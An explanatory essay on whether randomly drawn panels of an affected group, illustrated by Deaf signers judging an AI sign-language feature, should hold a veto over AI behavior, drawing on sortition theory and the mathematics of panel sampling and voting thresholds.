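# Randomly selected panels from an affected group as holders of a veto over AI behavior

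## What such a panel is and what it would decide

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lot instead of by election or appointment. Ancient Athens filled many offices this way, and courts in many countries still pick jurors by lot. Since the 1970s, governments and researchers have also used sortition to set up mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people, usually balanced by quotas, who hear evidence, deliberate and reach a conclusion. A mini-public normally represents the whole population of a town or country, but it could represent one part of it. A group panel is a mini-public whose members all belong to a single affected group, meaning the people whom some behavior of an AI system affects in a special way. Such a panel might hold a veto, which would let it stop a proposed or existing behavior but not decide what replaces it.

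### Why a group might want a veto

One AI system often serves a majority and several minorities, and the usual ways of setting its behavior favor the majority. Developers commonly train a chat assistant with a reward model, a program that predicts how well people will like an answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that using a single reward model for everyone lets the preferences of dominant groups suppress those of minorities. This can happen without ill will, because a change that slightly pleases 999 users in a thousand and badly harms the last one can still raise the average rating.

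Asking the public directly does not solve the problem. The AI company Anthropic had a roughly representative sample of Americans vote on principles for a chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the company kept the statements a majority backed and left minority views aside, whereas protecting minorities from majorities is one of the main purposes of constitutional law.

Several recent works therefore argue that affected people should have power as well as a hearing. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a "power right", under which communities could change a system's objectives, limit its uses or withdraw their authorization. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that affected people should have standing to contest the categories a system works with, in addition to any right to appeal its outputs. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, writing about military uses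 of AI in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), say most bluntly that community objections should "block projects rather than merely inform them". They argue that an institution can document a concern carefully, treat the paperwork as fulfilling its duty, and then do what it had planned.

A group can use a veto only through particular people who act on its behalf. Sahoo and colleagues would seat civil rights advocates and representatives of surveilled communities beside technical experts, with equal power, but they do not settle how a community picks its representatives. That choice matters because every way of choosing who speaks for a group whose members disagree carries its own moral priorities. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same observation about rules for combining people's preferences, whether consensus, equal weights or a random draw.

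### An invented example: the animated signer

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with many millions of users and plans to have it answer Deaf users through an animated figure that signs. Suppose the company has also agreed that Deaf signers may block the feature. The capital D marks people who belong to a signing culture, not everyone who cannot hear.

Some of the technology already exists. In August 2026, Google released a free tool for Android phones that turns American Sign Language into text, as Glenn reported in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (2026). The firm Signapse advertises a chat product that turns typed messages into signing.

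The British Deaf Association (2025) expects AI signing could bring a huge increase in translated websites. It also fears dangerous errors in hospitals and courts, the loss of regional dialects, and less work for human interpreters. Letting each user turn AI signing off would not prevent all of these harms. A Deaf patient who turns it off at home still loses out if the local hospital adopts it and stops booking interpreters. The case for a group decision is that some of the harm falls on the group as a whole.

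Members of an affected group may disagree, however. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 people on several continents, 33 of them deaf or hard of hearing, about sign language technology. Most favored developing it, but only one respondent had no concerns. The two most common concerns, with 28 mentions each, were that hearing people would make the money and that few deaf people would lead or contribute. Some respondents feared that the technology would replace interpreters, while others saw a use for it where no interpreter is available. Poor performance concerned 52% of the Deaf respondents and 25% of the hard-of-hearing ones, so a panel's verdict could depend on who counts as part of the affected group. Because the sample was small and self-selected, it shows the range of opinion but is weak evidence of how common each view is.

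There is also no complete list of signers. Hodge, Murray and colleagues call statistics about signing Deaf people "extremely limited" in *2022 Deaf Census Report* (2024). The 2021 census counted 21,635 people in England and Wales with British Sign Language as their first or preferred language, while the British Deaf Association's often-cited figure for the whole United Kingdom is 150,000, as Odell noted in *We are in desperate need of basic statistics about our deaf community* (2022). By the census figure, about one resident in 2,750 is a signer, so a random mailing of 30,000 letters, which is large even for a national mini-public, would reach roughly eleven signers.

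### How a mini-public works

For a question about a single feature, the natural format is the citizens' jury, a small randomly selected panel, often of 12 to 50 people, that questions witnesses over several days and gives a verdict. Ned Crosby developed it in the United States in 1971 for 12 to 24 jurors who meet for three to six days in a row. Later versions were larger, and the juries and similar panels in the OECD's collection average 34 members and about four days of meetings, according to Česnulaitytė in *Models of representative deliberative processes*.

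Organizers start from a sampling frame, the list or procedure they use to draw names, typically an electoral roll or a postal address file. They pick names at random and send invitations, at least 2,000 for a small population and up to about 30,000 for a country, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report from the same OECD collection. Complete contact lists are often missing or closed to organizers, even for the general public. Most people who get a letter do not volunteer, and those who do differ from those who do not, a distortion called self-selection.

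A second draw, among the volunteers only, tries to correct the imbalance. Organizers apply quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members from each category. The usual categories are age, gender, place, and some measure of income or education. The OECD calls the two draws together a civic lottery, and 59% of the cases in its collection used one. A panel of signers would need other quotas as well, perhaps for dialect, for the age at which people learned to sign, and for deafblind members. Setting those quotas fairly requires statistics that are in short supply.

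Organizers then send the members reading material and bring in experts and interested parties for questioning. In about a third of the OECD's cases, members could also request information or invite speakers themselves. A panel on the animated signer would have to receive all its evidence in sign language. It might watch the company's demonstration, then hear from linguists, interpreters and Deaf people who live hours from the nearest interpreter.

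Members then discuss the issue in small groups and in full session, with a neutral facilitator. The OECD defines deliberation as weighing evidence in search of common ground, and distinguishes it from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they trade concessions. Members usually look for a proposal that most of them can accept, and vote along the way or when they fail to agree. Larger assemblies tend to finish with a majority vote and often publish a minority report.

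Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, come closest to adapting this sequence for a veto. Their "consent assemblies" would replace millions of individual clicks in deciding whether companies may use people's data for a given purpose. An assembly could accept a proposal, accept it with conditions, or reject it. After a rejection, the company would have to bring an updated proposal to another assembly. Groups with special concerns would have their own assemblies, such as one imagined for people who use online accessibility features. The proposal is a design exercise with invented cases, and it would not give assemblies a full veto, because regulators and companies could still decline to follow a decision if they explained why.

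### How a veto differs from advice

That escape clause is normal. Nearly all the panels in the OECD's collection were advisory, and the Council of Europe, in *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)6* (2023), asks only that authorities explain their choices when they do not take a panel's results into account. Authorities still often act on the advice. Among 55 cases with follow-up data, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% and none in 11%. But the authorities chose which recommendations to carry out, and they may well have chosen the convenient ones.

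*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) defines levels for how much power a company or government gives a public process. At level 0 the organization decides alone. At level 1 the process informs its decision, and at level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the organization overrides it by a fixed procedure. From level 3 the public's decision is binding, and at level 4 the process also starts automatically when some condition is met. A veto over the animated signer needs level 3 because a veto is binding. It arguably needs level 4 too, because a company that could choose when to convene the panel could launch the signer first.

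A veto also only lets the panel block things. The panel can stop the animated signer but cannot order a version with better dialects or a fund for interpreters, though it can give its reasons, and a company that wants its feature will read them. Deciding only whether to block something is an odd task for a mini-public. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprint a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research body, under which an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it needs only a yes or a no, or if it concerns only a narrow interest group. A group's veto may fail both tests. The checklist is meant for broad public problems, so it does not show that a group panel would decide badly, but most experience with mini-publics comes from a different kind of work.

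Finally, a veto favors the existing state of affairs, because a new feature needs approval from both the company and the panel. This is useful where a mistake is hard to undo, for example if interpreters leave the profession and nobody trains new ones, but it is bad for a signer who has no interpreter now and gets nothing from a block. How strongly the veto favors the status quo depends on the voting rule. Suppose a panel of 40 splits 24 to 16 against the feature. If a simple majority can block, the feature stops. If blocking takes three quarters, the threshold Kyi and colleagues suggest for an assembly's recommendations, the feature goes ahead because 30 members would have to object. If the company instead needs the consent of three quarters, 11 objectors are enough to stop it.

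### Who else could hold the veto

Group leaders are people who hold office in the group by election, appointment, inheritance or custom, such as tribal council members or bishops. They are easy to find, can act within days, and remain in place to answer for their decisions. But the signers in the example have no government as a group. The closest equivalent is the officers of Deaf associations, but only association members elected them.

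Advocacy groups speak for the affected group without a mandate from all its members. Signers have several such organizations. The British Deaf Association describes itself as the UK's recognised representative body for British and Irish Sign Language. The World Federation of the Deaf, which joins organizations from 136 nations, says it represents about 70 million deaf people, according to Haraldsdóttir in *COSP17 Roundtable 1*. Such bodies know the subject far better than a newcomer could after four days, but their positions differ. The British association is in principle neither for nor against AI signing. In 2018 the World Federation and the international interpreters' association cautioned against replacing human signers with animated ones, in a statement that the British Deaf Association passed on. The European volume *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the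 shift to AI threatens the already fragile status of sign languages. A company that could choose which association held the veto might be able to determine the decision.

A ballot of all members excludes nobody in principle and needs no theory of representation, but it does need a list of eligible voters, which signers do not have. Turnout also differs between demographic groups, as Kyi and colleagues note in arguing for random selection, and few voters would spend days studying the question first. An open call is no better. Atwell and colleagues contacted over 120 people and organizations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups, but only 42 people filled in the survey, nine of them hearing.

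### Four tests for any holder

The same tests apply to any holder of the veto, whether a panel, a leader, an association or an electorate. The first is how closely the holder resembles the group, since one that differs from the members in age, region or opinion may block what most of them want. For a panel, this resemblance depends on the list it is drawn from, who agrees to serve, and the quotas used to select it.

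Representing the group perfectly doesn't ensure good reasoning, because the panel could still decide in ignorance. It is an open question how a group panel would be affected by enclave deliberation, which is discussion only among people who share a social position or an opinion. It may let members speak more freely, or it may harden their existing beliefs.

Capture is control of a decision-maker by someone with a stake in the decision, through money, information, agenda or selection. The company in the example wants the panel to approve its request and has the best demonstration. An association may want the panel to refuse, and may have the best contacts among possible members. The Council of Europe recommends that an independent body manage recruitment and that organizers guard against manipulation and disinformation.

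The last test is whether the signers who were not selected and the hearing majority, who may lose a feature because of people they never chose, accept the panel's decisions. Survey researchers use "legitimacy" to mean that people are willing to accept a decision as rightly made, while political theorists use it to mean that people ought to accept it, and a panel could have either kind without the other.

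Ovadya and colleagues use a similar but longer list of qualities, and they warn that giving binding power to a process that is weak on some of them can make a bad decision hard to reverse. Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. More days of evidence should improve the panel's reasoning, but fewer people with jobs or small children will accept the invitation, so the panel will resemble the affected group less closely.

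## Arguments for and against giving a random panel a group's veto

### McCormick's People's Tribunate

Political theorists have rarely discussed a veto held by a random panel of one group, but John McCormick of the University of Chicago has designed something close to it. His People's Tribunate is named after an office in ancient Rome, where the plebeians, the citizens outside the hereditary nobility, elected tribunes from their own ranks. A tribune could propose laws, but ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on Roman government, describes most of the job as "making things not happen".

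McCormick would replace the election with a lottery. *Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic* (McCormick 2010) argues that elections favor the rich even when anyone may stand. Wealth gives people a reputation, a distinguished appearance and skill in public speaking, and it lets them fund or bribe candidates who are not rich. Ancient democracies used lotteries to avoid this. *Machiavellian Democracy* (McCormick 2011) adds that the framers of modern constitutions guarded against officials and poor majorities, but seldom against the wealthy.

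McCormick's proposed Tribunate would have 51 members, each serving a single one-year term. The draw would exclude the wealthiest tenth of households and career officeholders. Each year the tribunes could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. They could also call one national referendum and start impeachment proceedings against one official in each branch of government, McCormick told Jubb and White in *Can democrats learn from Machiavelli?* Vetoes would need only a majority, so 26 people could strike down a federal law. Tribunes could be sanctioned for misconduct only after their term, when two thirds of the next year's tribunes could indict them individually or as a body, according to the review *McCormick, Machiavellian Democracy*, published by IUScholarWorks Journals.

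Like McCormick's tribunes, a group panel would be drawn by lot from a restricted pool and hold a binding veto, but it would protect a different kind of group. The tribunes stand for nine tenths of the population against the richest tenth, while signers are a tiny minority. McCormick is also wary of minority protections as a general approach. The philosopher Philip Pettit regards discrimination against ethnic, religious and aboriginal minorities as the most pressing kind of domination in democracies. According to the same review, McCormick objects that this focus has led to institutions that frustrate majorities and has drawn attention away from wealth. Supporters of a group veto can therefore use his design, but they have to get their justification from someone else.

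### How critics would change the design

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule admires the proposal but argues in *Power to the People* that if the tribunes may strike down only one statute a year, elites can have two bad ones passed and be sure of keeping one. An AI company could do this even more easily, because it can release several versions of the animated signer. Limiting a group's veto by subject rather than number would make more sense. The veto would then cover every behavior that affects the group in some defined way, and nothing else. Someone would still have to decide which behaviors qualify, and if the company does so, it can keep the hard cases away from the panel.

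Vermeule also expects elites to influence the tribunes through experts. Ordinary citizens need specialists to explain a complicated proposal, so an interested party can sway the panel through those specialists without bribing anyone on it. McCormick proposes using experts who are as non-partisan as possible, but Vermeule finds this weak because members of both parties can share an elite's assumptions. The animated signer would raise the same problem, since many of the people who understand it best would work for the company that built it. Limiting the panel to a veto does not solve this, because a panel needs good information to refuse something as much as to design it. Leaders and associations need experts too, but they have years to learn whom to trust.

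*Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), a review on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, also argues that McCormick's 51 tribunes are too few to mirror a country and few enough for lobbyists to approach individually. In the comments, the reviewer proposes a chamber of at least several hundred people who vote by secret ballot, so that a briber could not check how they voted. The reviewer would also forbid members to propose anything. A member who drafts a proposal speaks only for herself, because nobody selected her for her ideas, whereas the combined votes of a large sample show what the population would decide. On this view, McCormick's tribunes should not call referendums, but a random panel can properly accept or refuse other people's proposals.

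Graham Smith and David Owen (2011) questioned the need for a new body in *Machiavellian democratic innovations*, suggesting that trade unions and labor parties could act as tribunes. McCormick called this "an excellent point" when Jubb and White raised it, and added the free press to the list. But he thought that unions and the press had both weakened over the past generation, and that common people should have their own institution in any case. Whether his first reason applies depends on the group. If signers have strong associations, the case for a panel must rest on some advantage over a healthy association, such as reaching signers who never joined one.

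Other revisions would send the tribunes' objection to a larger public. The "neo-tribunes" in *Why don’t philosophers propose institutional reforms?* could not veto a law themselves, but could trigger a referendum on repealing it. After three failed referendums, a new draw would replace them all. Machiavelli had proposed something similar for Florence. His provosts could suspend a measure while they appealed to the Great Council, a broad assembly of citizens. A referendum suits McCormick's nine tenths, who would win if they agreed. It would defeat the purpose of a veto for signers, because the hearing majority would make the final decision. The referendum would have to be held among signers only, and they have no electoral roll.

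Vergara (2022), in *Republican Constitutionalism*, also keeps random selection but puts the randomly selected office under a network of local councils. The councils, open to ordinary citizens, could veto and repeal laws, while the office would investigate corruption and make sure officials carried out the councils' decisions. A group with many local clubs could copy this structure, although people far from a club would have less say.

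Some authors would give the tribunes more to do. Prinz and Westphal (2023), in *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, want a fully random tribunate to put neglected conflicts on the agenda and experiment with policy, as well as contest concentrated power. Austrup (2024), in *Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation*, separates "editorial" power, which lets citizens contest and oversee decisions, from "authorial" power, which lets them help make law. He argues that citizens need both, because the rich influence legislatures from outside, through money and media, and from inside, by holding many of the seats. A group veto gives only editorial power, so by his argument the group would need authorial power too.

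### Why a group might be entitled to a veto

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known argument for a group veto in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She held that neutral-looking rules often express the dominant group's experience, so treating everyone identically can preserve a disadvantage. She proposed that oppressed groups get public money to organize, that decision-makers have to show they had considered the groups' proposals, and that each group be able to veto policies that affect it directly. Her examples of such policies were reproductive policy for women and reservation land use for American Indians.

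Young restricted the veto to oppressed or disadvantaged groups, so stamp collectors or a political party would not qualify. Her test of direct effect is harder to apply. The animated signer affects signers directly, but it also affects interpreters, the hearing children of Deaf parents, and hospitals that cannot find an interpreter at night. Her argument is strongest where the group is affected much more than everyone else, and it weakens as a refusal does more harm to outsiders. Young also relied on groups to organize themselves, in practice perhaps through associations, and did not call for random selection.

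Any power reserved for one group conflicts with the principle that all citizens have the same political rights. In *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, Harting (2023) defends bodies that exclude the rich against this objection by comparing them with strikes. Some philosophers hold that workers may occupy a factory, infringing the owner's property rights, when they have no other effective means of resisting oppression. Harting argues that citizens may likewise set aside full formal equality when it leaves most of them powerless in practice. This argument depends on the claim that ordinary, equal institutions have failed. The case for a group's veto needs similar evidence, and a company that had already consulted signers well and changed its plans accordingly could fairly reply that consultation had not failed.

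A second worry, which Harting takes more seriously, is that an institution defined by a social division may make that division look natural and permanent. He would therefore treat class-specific bodies as temporary and have them work toward a society that no longer needs them. That idea needs adjusting for signers, since many Deaf people value their language and culture and do not want the group to disappear. The veto could still expire once the disadvantage that justifies it ends, for example when signers hold real power in the firms and public bodies that decide on sign language technology.

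In *Is Democracy Possible?* (1985), the Australian philosopher John Burnheim proposed "demarchy", a system that would replace the central state with many separate bodies, each in charge of one function such as water supply or local schools. Each body's members would be chosen by lot from volunteers, in a way that made them statistically representative of the people with a substantial interest in that function. People without a substantial interest would have no say.

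Burnheim would divide the seats on a demarchic body according to what people stand to gain or lose. Interpreters and hospitals have a material interest in the animated signer, so they would get seats too, and signers could lose the vote. Young would give signers the final decision because outsiders have dominated them. A group panel with a veto follows Young in giving the power to the group and Burnheim in choosing the panel's members at random.

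### A sample of the group or a person who shares its trait

A Deaf association's president and a randomly chosen Deaf signer resemble the people they act for in different ways. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished these two forms of representation in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). In what she called the microcosmic form, the whole assembly is a representative sample of the population, as it would be if chosen by lot. In the selective form, the rules add representatives who share a particular trait, for instance by reserving seats for women or drawing districts in which a minority can elect its own candidate.

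Organizers of a group panel first limit it to people who share a trait, such as being signers, and then draw a random sample from them. Group leaders usually share the trait but aren't a representative sample of the people who have it. A group president who is Deaf, university-educated and from London shares one important experience with a retired Deaf factory worker in Wales, but they may disagree on whether an imperfect machine interpreter is better than none.

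Mansbridge thought that shared experience matters most when a group has good reason to mistrust outsiders and when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked out what the group wants on a new question. Many AI behaviors raise such questions. An association's officers can't have a settled mandate on a feature that did not exist at the last election, so they must guess how members would react, whereas a panel can find out, at least for the kinds of people on it.

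She also argued that people chosen at random will probably have less political skill and expertise than people who win elections, a loss she did not see when voters choose among candidates who all share the trait. This gives elected leaders an advantage over a panel. She also warned against essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some identity that outsiders lack. A random sample partly protects against this because it brings together members who disagree, while disagreement is easier to overlook when one person speaks for the group.

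### What the lot offers

Drawing lots gives each member of the group the same chance of serving. In McCormick's Tribunate that chance would be well below one in four million a year, so its value is mostly symbolic. The chance is higher in small groups. If the organizers could reach all 21,635 people whom the census counted as signers in England and Wales, and all were eligible and willing, each would have about a one in 540 chance of serving on a panel of 40. Monthly panels would raise that to about one in 45 per year. But Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), object that even with a fair draw, people who are not drawn lose the influence that a vote gives everybody.

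The stronger argument for random selection concerns incentives. Alexander Guerrero's *Against Elections* (2014) argues that elections control politicians only if voters can tell what the politicians are doing, which most voters cannot do on complicated subjects. Organized interests can, so they pay for campaigns and receive favorable policies in return. Guerrero would replace the general legislature with many single-issue ones, each with 300 members chosen by lot for three-year terms. These members would not have to raise campaign money or seek reelection, and an industry could not groom them in advance because nobody would know who would be chosen.

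The argument also applies to groups. An association may depend on grants from the technology company it is supposed to judge, and its director may want to stay on good terms with ministers. A panel member who returns to an ordinary job after four days has less to lose. But random selection protects against such influence only until the organizers draw the names. Signers often know one another, and a company could offer members consulting work after the verdict. Banning such offers for some years would help, though it would also keep some knowledgeable people from doing work they want.

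The voting rule also affects how easily someone could buy a result. If a block needs three quarters of the votes, a company that wants approval must win over slightly more than a quarter of the panel. If approval needs three quarters, the company must win over that many. The reverse is true for an association that wants a refusal. No threshold protects the panel equally against both, so the organizers have to decide which party they fear more.

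Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), accepts part of Guerrero's case but draws a narrower conclusion. He thinks random citizens make poor legislators, because drafting laws is open-ended and gives staff, experts and facilitators many opportunities to steer the result. He would instead use random panels for oversight, where officials are strongly tempted to serve themselves or their allies. If he is right that narrower tasks leave fewer openings for manipulation, limiting a panel to a veto makes it harder to capture as well as less powerful. The company still writes the question, though, and a panel that must accept or reject ten features together has less choice than one that can judge them separately.

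### Nobody authorized the panel, and nobody can remove it

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, concludes in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the members of a random panel have no mandate to decide for others. Voters choose a member of Parliament to speak for their district, but nobody chooses the panel's members, and resembling the population does not give them permission to make binding decisions for it.

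One reply is that panel members take on a representative role even without an election. Hélène Landemore, in *Open Democracy* (2020), reports that 65% of members of the French citizens' convention on climate said they did not speak only for themselves. But members' view of their role does not show that anyone else had authorized them to fill it. A better reply is that the group could authorize the procedure instead of the individual members, by approving the rules of the draw and later changing them if it wished. Similarly, voters elect the legislators who set up jury trials, though not the individual jurors.

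For signers, having the group approve the rules only moves the problem back one step, because some set of people has to count as the group for that approval. An association could call a vote, but mostly its own members would hear of it. The objection is stronger against advocacy groups, since the people who run them often have no mandate beyond their members or donors. It is weakest against elected leaders, provided that most of the group could vote for them. Hereditary leaders' claim to represent the group depends on whether members still accept the custom that put them in office.

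A panel that can only refuse needs less authorization from the group it represents. A representative who signs a treaty commits other people to new duties, while a panel that rejects an animated sign-language interpreter only preserves the status quo. But a Deaf patient who has no human interpreter when he needs one may reasonably object that he never gave 40 strangers the right to keep the tool from him.

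Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2021), point out that elections let voters pick people who seem able and well-intentioned, and give those people a reason to keep performing well. Random selection does neither, so a bored or careless panel member loses nothing by voting without having read the evidence.

Elections do these jobs imperfectly. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), found that American state politicians greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, even though they could be voted out. Accountability can also take other forms. Athens examined the conduct of its randomly chosen magistrates when they left office, and the assembly could dismiss them earlier. Mansbridge has argued that members of random bodies can be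 accountable by explaining their decisions to each other and to the public, even when no one can punish them.

The power to remove members has little practical use when a panel meets for only four days. Letting a later panel reverse the decision would matter more. Owen and Smith, in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, treat rotation and a defined mandate as conditions for a sound lottery-chosen legislature, and both are simple to arrange for a veto. Each panel could judge one proposal and dissolve, and the company could bring a better version to different people. The company must not be able to return at will, or it could keep asking until a panel approved. If each independent panel had a 30% chance of approving a proposal, three attempts would give the company a 66% chance of approval. A rule that only a substantially changed proposal can return would largely prevent this.

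Secret voting helps protect the panel against bribery because outsiders cannot confirm how a member voted, but it also means the group cannot ask individual members to defend their votes. The panel could still explain its decision by publishing joint reasons and a minority statement, both without names.

### Inexperience and weak bargaining

Members of a random panel have usually never read a technical evaluation or questioned a company's lawyer. This inexperience matters a great deal for writing policy and somewhat less for judging a finished proposal. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, illustrated the division between proposing and deciding with two girls sharing a cake. One cuts and the other chooses, so the first has a strong reason to cut evenly. Equality by Lot uses the story to argue that elected politicians should propose laws and a random assembly should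 accept or reject them.

Unlike the two girls, the panel gets no cake if it refuses the piece it is offered, and the company knows this. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled the consequences in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), in which a committee makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose a company wants an animated signer to replace human interpreters everywhere, including in courts and hospitals. On a scale of how widely the signer is used, that is 10, and the present position is 0 because there is no animated signer now. The median panel member, the one with equal numbers on either side, would like it on websites and in train stations, which is 4, and dislikes any other outcome in proportion to its distance from 4. This member finds 0 and 8 equally bad. The company can therefore propose 7.9, and a panel that decides by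 majority will accept it, because 7.9 is slightly nearer to 4 than 0 is. The veto stops the company from going to 10, but the median member is hardly better off than with no animated signer.

The result changes if the panel can credibly threaten to refuse 7.9 and wait for 4. A group leader who deals with the company every year can build a reputation for turning down poor offers. An association can also drop its objection to one feature in return for money for interpreters. A panel that meets once and dissolves can't build a reputation or make such trades. This is the objection that a block-only power makes most serious, and it counts more against panels than against leaders or advocacy groups.

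Letting the panel set conditions would restore some bargaining power. It could refuse 7.9 and write that signers would accept a version limited to websites and stations, which would give the next panel a reason to hold out. The consent assemblies of Kyi and colleagues include such an option. But setting conditions is closer to writing policy, so it would reopen the opportunities for manipulation that worried Bagg. Alternatively, a standing body representing the group could negotiate first, and a random panel could then judge the result. The negotiators would have experience, and they would know that other members of the group could reject a deal that served only the negotiators.

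### Outvoted members and blind deference

Lafont's main objection applies even to a panel that is honest, skilled and perfectly representative at the start. She holds that people who must live under a decision are entitled to reasons they can accept, and should be able to influence the decision if they cannot accept the reasons given. Deliberation is meant to change panel members' minds, since a poll could record the views they already hold, but afterward they no longer think as the wider group does. Other people must then obey conclusions they did not reach and may reject. Lafont calls this blind deference and considers it incompatible with self-government.

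Signers who were not drawn and hearing users who lose a feature would both have to defer to a panel of signers. The signers can at least say that people like them decided. Drawing the panel by lot gives hearing users no such reason to defer, so they need an argument, such as Young's, for letting signers decide at all, whichever body holds the veto. Surveys could show whether either set of people accepts such decisions in practice.

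Defenders of panels with binding powers reply that a few days of evidence don't turn ordinary people into an elite. They argue that anyone can become informed through a class or a reading group and still be ordinary, and that panel members soon go back to living under the rules they made. The political scientist Dimitri Courant adds that members remain everyone else's equals because only chance separates them. These replies answer the charge of elitism better than the charge that panels require everyone else to defer to them. If my neighbor attends four days of hearings and comes back opposed to something I want, the fact that she is my equal gives me no reason to think she is right.

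A more effective reply is that Lafont may be inconsistent in accepting judicial review but rejecting panels with binding power. She defends judicial review, under which unelected judges can strike down laws, because it lets any citizen demand a public justification for a law that may violate their rights. A court's ruling starts an argument that the legislature and the public can continue. Her critics ask why a binding panel could not do the same, since its members are more like the public than judges are. Lafont wants mini-publics to contest majority opinion and call for issues to be re-examined, but not to decide them.

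The comparison with courts is stronger for a panel that can only block, because a veto is closer to striking down a law than to passing one. The comparison works best when the refusal is provisional. If the panel must publish its reasons, signers outside it can respond, and a changed proposal can go to a new panel, then those who disagree can contest the decision. A permanent refusal without reasons would be as bad as Lafont fears, and perhaps worse for the signer who wanted the feature, because no later election would give him a chance to get it back.

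Leaders and advocacy groups also ask for deference. An association's officers learn things their members do not know, and they often decide without publishing the evidence. Members can vote out elected officers or resign, but signers who never joined can do neither. Without any veto, signers defer to the company, whose managers they did not elect and whose internal evidence they may never see. Lafont's objection is therefore a strong reason to prefer an open vote of the whole group where one is practical, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the company where it is not.

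## The mathematics of drawing a panel from a group

When a group cannot hold an informed vote of all its members, a random panel can stand in for that vote. It does this well if it usually reaches the decision the whole group would have reached after hearing the same evidence. How often it does so depends on the panel's size, the number of votes needed for a veto and, above all, who is in the pool that organizers draw from.

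### How often a panel agrees with its group

Suppose 55% of signers would block the animated signer if all of them sat through the hearings. Organizers pick n signers at random, and each votes as he or she would have voted in that imaginary full assembly. The number of votes to block then follows the binomial distribution, under which the chance of exactly k such votes is

P(k) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × 0.55^k × 0.45^(n − k)

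where n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. Adding up P(k) for every k above half the panel gives the chance of a block by simple majority. It is about 69% for a panel of 25, which needs 13 votes, and about 82% for a panel of 100, which needs 51. So a panel of 25 would let through a feature that most signers oppose almost one time in three.

Larger panels reflect the group more accurately, but the improvement is slow. The typical gap between the panel's split and the group's is 10 percentage points with 25 members and 5 points with 100, so halving it takes four times as many people. If the group is split 55 to 45, a panel needs about 270 members to side with the majority 95% of the time. Lopsided questions need far fewer. If 70% of signers would block, a panel of 25 does so 98% of the time. Small panels mostly go wrong on close questions, where nearly half the group would have disliked the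 correct decision too.

The formula assumes that every signer is equally likely to serve. Of its assumptions, this one fails most badly in practice. The formula also assumes that the panel is a small part of the group. When it is not, the typical error is slightly smaller than the formula predicts, by about a tenth for a panel of 40 drawn from a group of 200.

The formula treats the votes as independent, although panel members hear the same witnesses and talk to each other. If one persuasive speaker can sway many of them, extra members add less. If the correlation between any two members' votes is ρ, n members are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a ρ of 0.05, a panel of 25 is equivalent to about 11 independent voters and a panel of 100 to about 17. Four panels of 25 that never meet would be equivalent to about 45, so an organizer with 100 people may do better to split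 them into four panels and add their votes together.

A random panel can also leave out a small subgroup entirely. If deafblind people make up 5% of signers, a random panel of 25 has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of including no deafblind member. It takes 59 members to bring that risk below 5%.

### What the threshold does

The voting rule can matter more than the panel's size. Suppose 60% of signers would block the feature and the panel has 45 members.

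| Rule | Votes needed | Chance that the feature is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority can block | 23 to block | 91% |
| Two thirds can block | 30 to block | 22% |
| Three quarters can block | 34 to block | 2% |
| Two thirds must permit | 30 to permit | 99.97% |

When 60% of signers want to use the veto, it usually fails under the two-thirds rule for blocking. A vote of all signers would also fall short of two thirds, so bad luck in the draw has little to do with this. A larger panel would block less often because its split would be closer to the group's. With 450 members, the chance of blocking drops to about 0.2%. The three-quarters threshold that Kyi and colleagues suggest makes a veto nearly useless to a group divided 60 to 40.

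The last row reverses the default, so the feature needs the panel's permission and 16 objectors can stop it. Under this rule, the panel would give permission only 22% of the time even if 60% of signers favored the feature. Requiring permission therefore suits features whose harm would be hard to undo. If the company could withdraw a feature the following month, the power to block it by simple majority seems enough.

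### Who volunteers

All these figures assume that everyone invited accepts. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5% do. People who feel strongly about a question are more likely to give up several days for it, so sending more letters can fill the panel without making its opinions match the group's.

Suppose signers are evenly split, and 6% of opponents volunteer but only 3% of supporters do. Among 2,000 invited signers, 60 opponents and 30 supporters volunteer, so two thirds of the pool is opposed. A panel of 25 drawn from these 90 people has an opposed majority 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair draw from all signers.

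More generally, if a share p of the group is opposed and opponents are r times as likely to volunteer, their share of the pool is rp / (rp + 1 − p). When r is 2, opponents are a majority of the pool as soon as they make up more than a third of the group. If 40% of signers are opposed, the pool is 57% opposed. If the pool is large, a panel of 25 would then block the feature about 77% of the time against the wishes of most signers, and a panel of 100 about 91% of the time. A larger panel reflects the pool more closely, which reduces chance error but makes any bias in the pool more likely to determine the result.

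The bias could also run the other way, if people who enjoy new technology are more willing to spend four days discussing it. Critics of a citizens' jury on nuclear waste in South Australia complained that opponents had selected themselves. Such complaints are hard to settle afterward, because nobody knows what the people who ignored the letter thought.

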